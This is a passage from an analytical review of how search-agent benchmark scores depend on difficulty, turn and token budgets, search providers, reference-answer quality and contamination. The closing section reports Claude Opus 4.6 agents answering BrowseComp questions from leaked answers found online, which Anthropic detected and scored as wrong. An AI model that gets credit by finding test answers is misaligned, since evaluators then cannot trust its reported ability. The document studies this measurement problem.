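*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fitted a model to agents' results on a range of tasks. The model gives an agent a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% when its ability is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Given one success and one failure picked at random, the fitted model assigned the success a higher probability 93.7% of the time. That is a good fit, but the figure comes from results the researchers had already observed, so it doesn't show how well the model predicts new ones.

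The formula can be rearranged as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

The left side is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a grade measures a difficulty that is the same for everyone, going from easy to hard questions should lower everyone's log-odds by the same amount, whatever their ability.

*Needle in the Web*, by Wang and colleagues, reports results that can be used to check this. GPT-4o answered 130 easy queries correctly and 92 incorrectly, so its log-odds were ln(130/92), or 0.35. It answered 26 hard queries correctly and 186 incorrectly, which gives −1.97, a drop of about 2.3. The table shows the same calculation for the other systems and for the experts, assuming that the experts tried 28 queries of each grade.

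| | Easy, correct | Hard, correct | Log-odds, easy | Log-odds, hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 130 of 222 | 26 of 212 | 0.35 | −1.97 | 2.3 |
| Search-R1 | 113 of 222 | 21 of 212 | 0.04 | −2.21 | 2.2 |
| DeepResearcher | 128 of 222 | 27 of 212 | 0.31 | −1.92 | 2.2 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 119 of 222 | 29 of 212 | 0.14 | −1.84 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 103 of 222 | 28 of 212 | −0.14 | −1.88 | 1.7 |
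| CognitiveKernel-Pro | 37 of 222 | 16 of 212 | −1.61 | −2.51 | 0.9 |
| Experts | 24 of 28 | 22 of 28 | 1.79 | 1.30 | 0.5 |

The experts' log-odds fell by only about 0.5. If they had fallen by 2.3, like GPT-4o's, the experts would have solved about ten of the 28 hard queries instead of 22.

The two drops differ by 1.8, with a standard error of about 0.75. Most of this uncertainty comes from the experts, who failed on only four easy and six hard queries. If the true drops were equal, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 65. The grade therefore probably doesn't measure one difficulty shared by people and agents. GPT-4o attempted all 663 queries and the experts only 84 of them, so comparing both on those 84 would give better evidence.

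The agents don't seem to share one difficulty scale either. CognitiveKernel-Pro's log-odds fell by only 0.9, mainly because it already did badly on the easy queries. It tests pages for exact phrases, which hurt it at every grade. The formula has no term for a fault that is specific to one system and unrelated to the question.

### Larger budgets and more attempts

A failure is more likely to reflect a limit of the agent if it persists when the agent is given more time, a different search engine or all the evidence. The same is true if someone has confirmed the reference answer, or if newer models also fail. Researchers have made each of these checks to some extent, but seldom on the same questions.

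The clearest evidence on budgets comes from OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* results of 2026. OpenRouter is a company that gives developers access to many models through one service. It tested the same models with limits of 1, 5 and 25 search turns and with several search providers. The models saw only excerpts from the search results and couldn't open pages. These are the percentages of correct answers for the combinations with results at all three limits:

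| Model | Search provider | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Perplexity | 35.8 | 66.5 | 89.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Parallel | 30.8 | 57.8 | 86.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Exa | 29.4 | 52.5 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Perplexity | 46.3 | 65.2 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Parallel | 43.7 | 60.2 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Exa | 46.7 | 60.1 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 41.8 | 59.0 | 77.8 |
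| GPT-5.6 Luna | Perplexity | 33.7 | 57.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Exa | 33.0 | 48.0 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Parallel | 23.7 | 42.5 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Parallel | 20.0 | 35.2 | 69.1 |

Raising the limit from 1 turn to 25 increased every score by 31 to 56 points, so most of the failures at one turn were due to the turn limit. In some of them, the model ran out of turns before answering. In a published example, the model had to name a comic character who talks to the audience. It used its only turn on two broad searches, found many candidates and never gave an answer, which OpenRouter scored as zero.

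The budget also changed the ranking. With Perplexity's search, Sol was about 10 points ahead of Opus 5 at one turn and about 7 behind at 25. In log-odds, the extra turns raised Opus 5's score by 2.7 and Sol's by 1.7. If the extra turns had made every question easier by a fixed amount, the two increases would have been equal. An estimate of a model's ability therefore applies only to the budget used to measure it.

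A larger token limit doesn't help every model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes BrowseComp runs with limits from one million to ten million tokens, in which the agent summarised its record when the record grew too long. Opus 4.6 didn't reach the limit on most questions, but a higher one made a substantial difference on very hard questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, didn't benefit from a higher limit. Its failures are therefore better evidence of the limits of its ability than the failures of a model that ran out of tokens, though a different way of managing its record might still have helped.

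Repeated attempts can show whether a failure is stable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved about four times as many LoHoSearch questions in at least one of sixteen attempts as in a single attempt, so it can solve many of the questions it fails on a given attempt. The Anthropic document reports a much smaller gain on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites such as online shops. Opus 4.6 completed 68% of the tasks on an average attempt and 74% at least once in five. The quarter or so of tasks that it failed all five times may be beyond its ability, but a broken task or a faulty grader would also produce repeated failures.

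### Other search providers

OpenRouter's results also show how much the search provider matters. At 25 turns, Opus 5 scored about 7 points higher with Perplexity than with Exa, and Luna scored 18 points higher with Perplexity than with Parallel. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheapest of the four models, scored 77.0% with Perplexity, 69.1% with Parallel, and 67.4% with Exa. Its score with Perplexity nearly matched Sol's scores with the other providers.

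Each run used between 99 and 1,241 questions, so some of these gaps may come from the choice of questions. OpenRouter tested Opus 5 on more than 560 questions with each provider, so Opus 5's 7-point gap is fairly reliable if the sets were equally hard. The 77.0% for DeepSeek comes from only 100 questions.

The best provider for one model may not be best for another. Parallel did better than Exa with Opus 5, about the same with Sol, and much worse with Luna. The models write different queries, which may suit different search engines. A researcher who compared providers using only one model could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

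Scores for GPT-5.4 vary even more. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a list of published results, gives 82.7% from OpenAI and four scores between 40% and 53% from tests by Parallel. *LiveBrowseComp* gives 72.1%. Parallel's tests limited the model to 25 searches and page visits, and the score depended on the search service. Parallel sells the two services that came first and second, so its ranking deserves some caution, but the spread is too wide to blame on one company's interests. The same model can look mediocre or close to the best on the same benchmark, depending on its tools and budget.

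These totals don't show whether the same questions fail with every provider. If Opus 5 failed a question with Perplexity but solved it with Exa, the failure would probably be due to retrieval or luck. Repeated failures on the same question with all three providers would more likely reflect a limit of the model.

### Complete evidence and checked answers

When given the evidence instead of having to search for it, GPT-4.1 answered nearly every BrowseComp-Plus question. Its low score with search was therefore mostly not due to an inability to combine facts.

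Agents have more trouble with evidence when they find it among many other results. *LiveBrowseComp* measured how often evidence from a supporting document appeared in a model's reasoning or answer within three rounds of the model retrieving it. For the four models tested, the rate was between 25% and 32%. This probably understates how much they used, because a document may support something the model already knew, and the model may return to it after more than three rounds. Still, the low rates fit the results on WebDetective and BrowseComp-Plus.

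Wrong reference answers limit the score any agent can reach. Nobody appears to have published a separate audit of all of BrowseComp's answers, but GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, so no more than about 8.5% of them can be wrong unless the model had seen the answers somewhere. If 4% of the questions were faulty, they would account for almost half of Astra's failures but only about one in 25 of GPT-4o's. As agents improve, a larger share of their failures therefore comes from faults in the benchmark rather than from the agents' own limits.

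Harder questions can also be harder to check, as LoHoSearch's annotators found. For *LiveBrowseComp*, reviewers followed each question's chain of evidence from page to page. Several language models then proposed other answers, and people checked whether any of those answers met every condition in the question. The researchers removed questions with more than one valid answer. Models still scored 28% to 43% on the remaining questions, so bad reference answers are unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores.

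Even a checked answer can depend on a judgement. One BrowseComp-ZH question in Lan and colleagues' paper asks for a singer who released a first album at "around" 22. The reference answer is a singer who was 21, and Lan and colleagues reject another who was 20. The second singer also appears to fail a different clue, so the reference answer is probably right, but the album clue alone wouldn't decide between the two.

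The grader adds some uncertainty too. Zhao and colleagues found that a single combination of judge model and instructions could be too strict or too lenient, so they graded every answer twice, using a different model and instructions each time, and averaged the two scores.

### Newer models

If a newer model solves a question with the same tools and budget, the earlier failure was a limit of the older model, not of search agents in general. Most published comparisons change the tools and budget along with the model. In a closer comparison from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 20 points higher on BrowseComp than Claude Opus 4.5 with the same average number of tokens. Training alone can also raise the limit without making the model larger, as FORT's gains with a four-billion-parameter model showed.

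Better scores on an old benchmark don't guarantee equal progress on a new one. Among the eleven models in the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, BrowseComp scores correlated at 0.79 with scores on BrowseComp-ZH, but only at 0.53 with scores on the new questions about recent facts. GLM-5.1 led the open models on BrowseComp with 68.0% and scored 33.9% on the new questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the eleven, 51.4%, but outscored GLM-5.1 on the new questions, with 37.6%. With only eleven models, both correlations are imprecise. The pattern is consistent with some models benefiting more than others from what they remember.

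### Answers in the search results

An agent can also get a question right by finding the benchmark's answer online, which makes the question easier without any improvement in searching. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this on six sets of medical questions, mostly with the agent Tongyi DeepResearch. It distinguishes search results that only point to a benchmark, pages that contain the wording or source of a question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer.

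Only pages that contained the answers consistently helped. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found such pages for 24% of the questions and answered about 95% of those correctly. On the other five sets, it found them for 1% to 8% of questions. Old exam questions circulate widely on revision websites and forums, which probably explains why MedMCQA was the worst affected. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the automatic detector missed about one in six leaks on the set that people checked in full.

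The researchers report that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%, but this figure is doubtful. It appears to come from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those where no search result pointed to a benchmark. These two groups may differ in difficulty, and the agent found a leaked answer to only three of the 149 questions. Even if it had failed all three without the leaks, its score would have dropped by only 2 points. On MedMCQA, leaving out the questions with leaked answers lowers the score from 87% to about 85%. The inflation there could be larger, since the agent might have failed many of those questions without the leaks.

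Frequent leaks don't necessarily inflate scores much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another exam set. But it scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so it evidently didn't need the leaks to answer most of the questions. Leaks can also be hard to distinguish from good research. Valyu, a commercial research agent, had no leaks on MedQA but a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of medical papers that a competent searcher would look for anyway.

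BrowseComp is better protected than old medical exams because OpenAI distributes the questions in encrypted form, but some answers have leaked anyway. In March 2026, Anthropic revised Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores after improving its method for detecting answers obtained by unintended means. It found three more such cases in the best single-agent run and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent version, it found 11 cases, blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still answered eight of the 11 correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.
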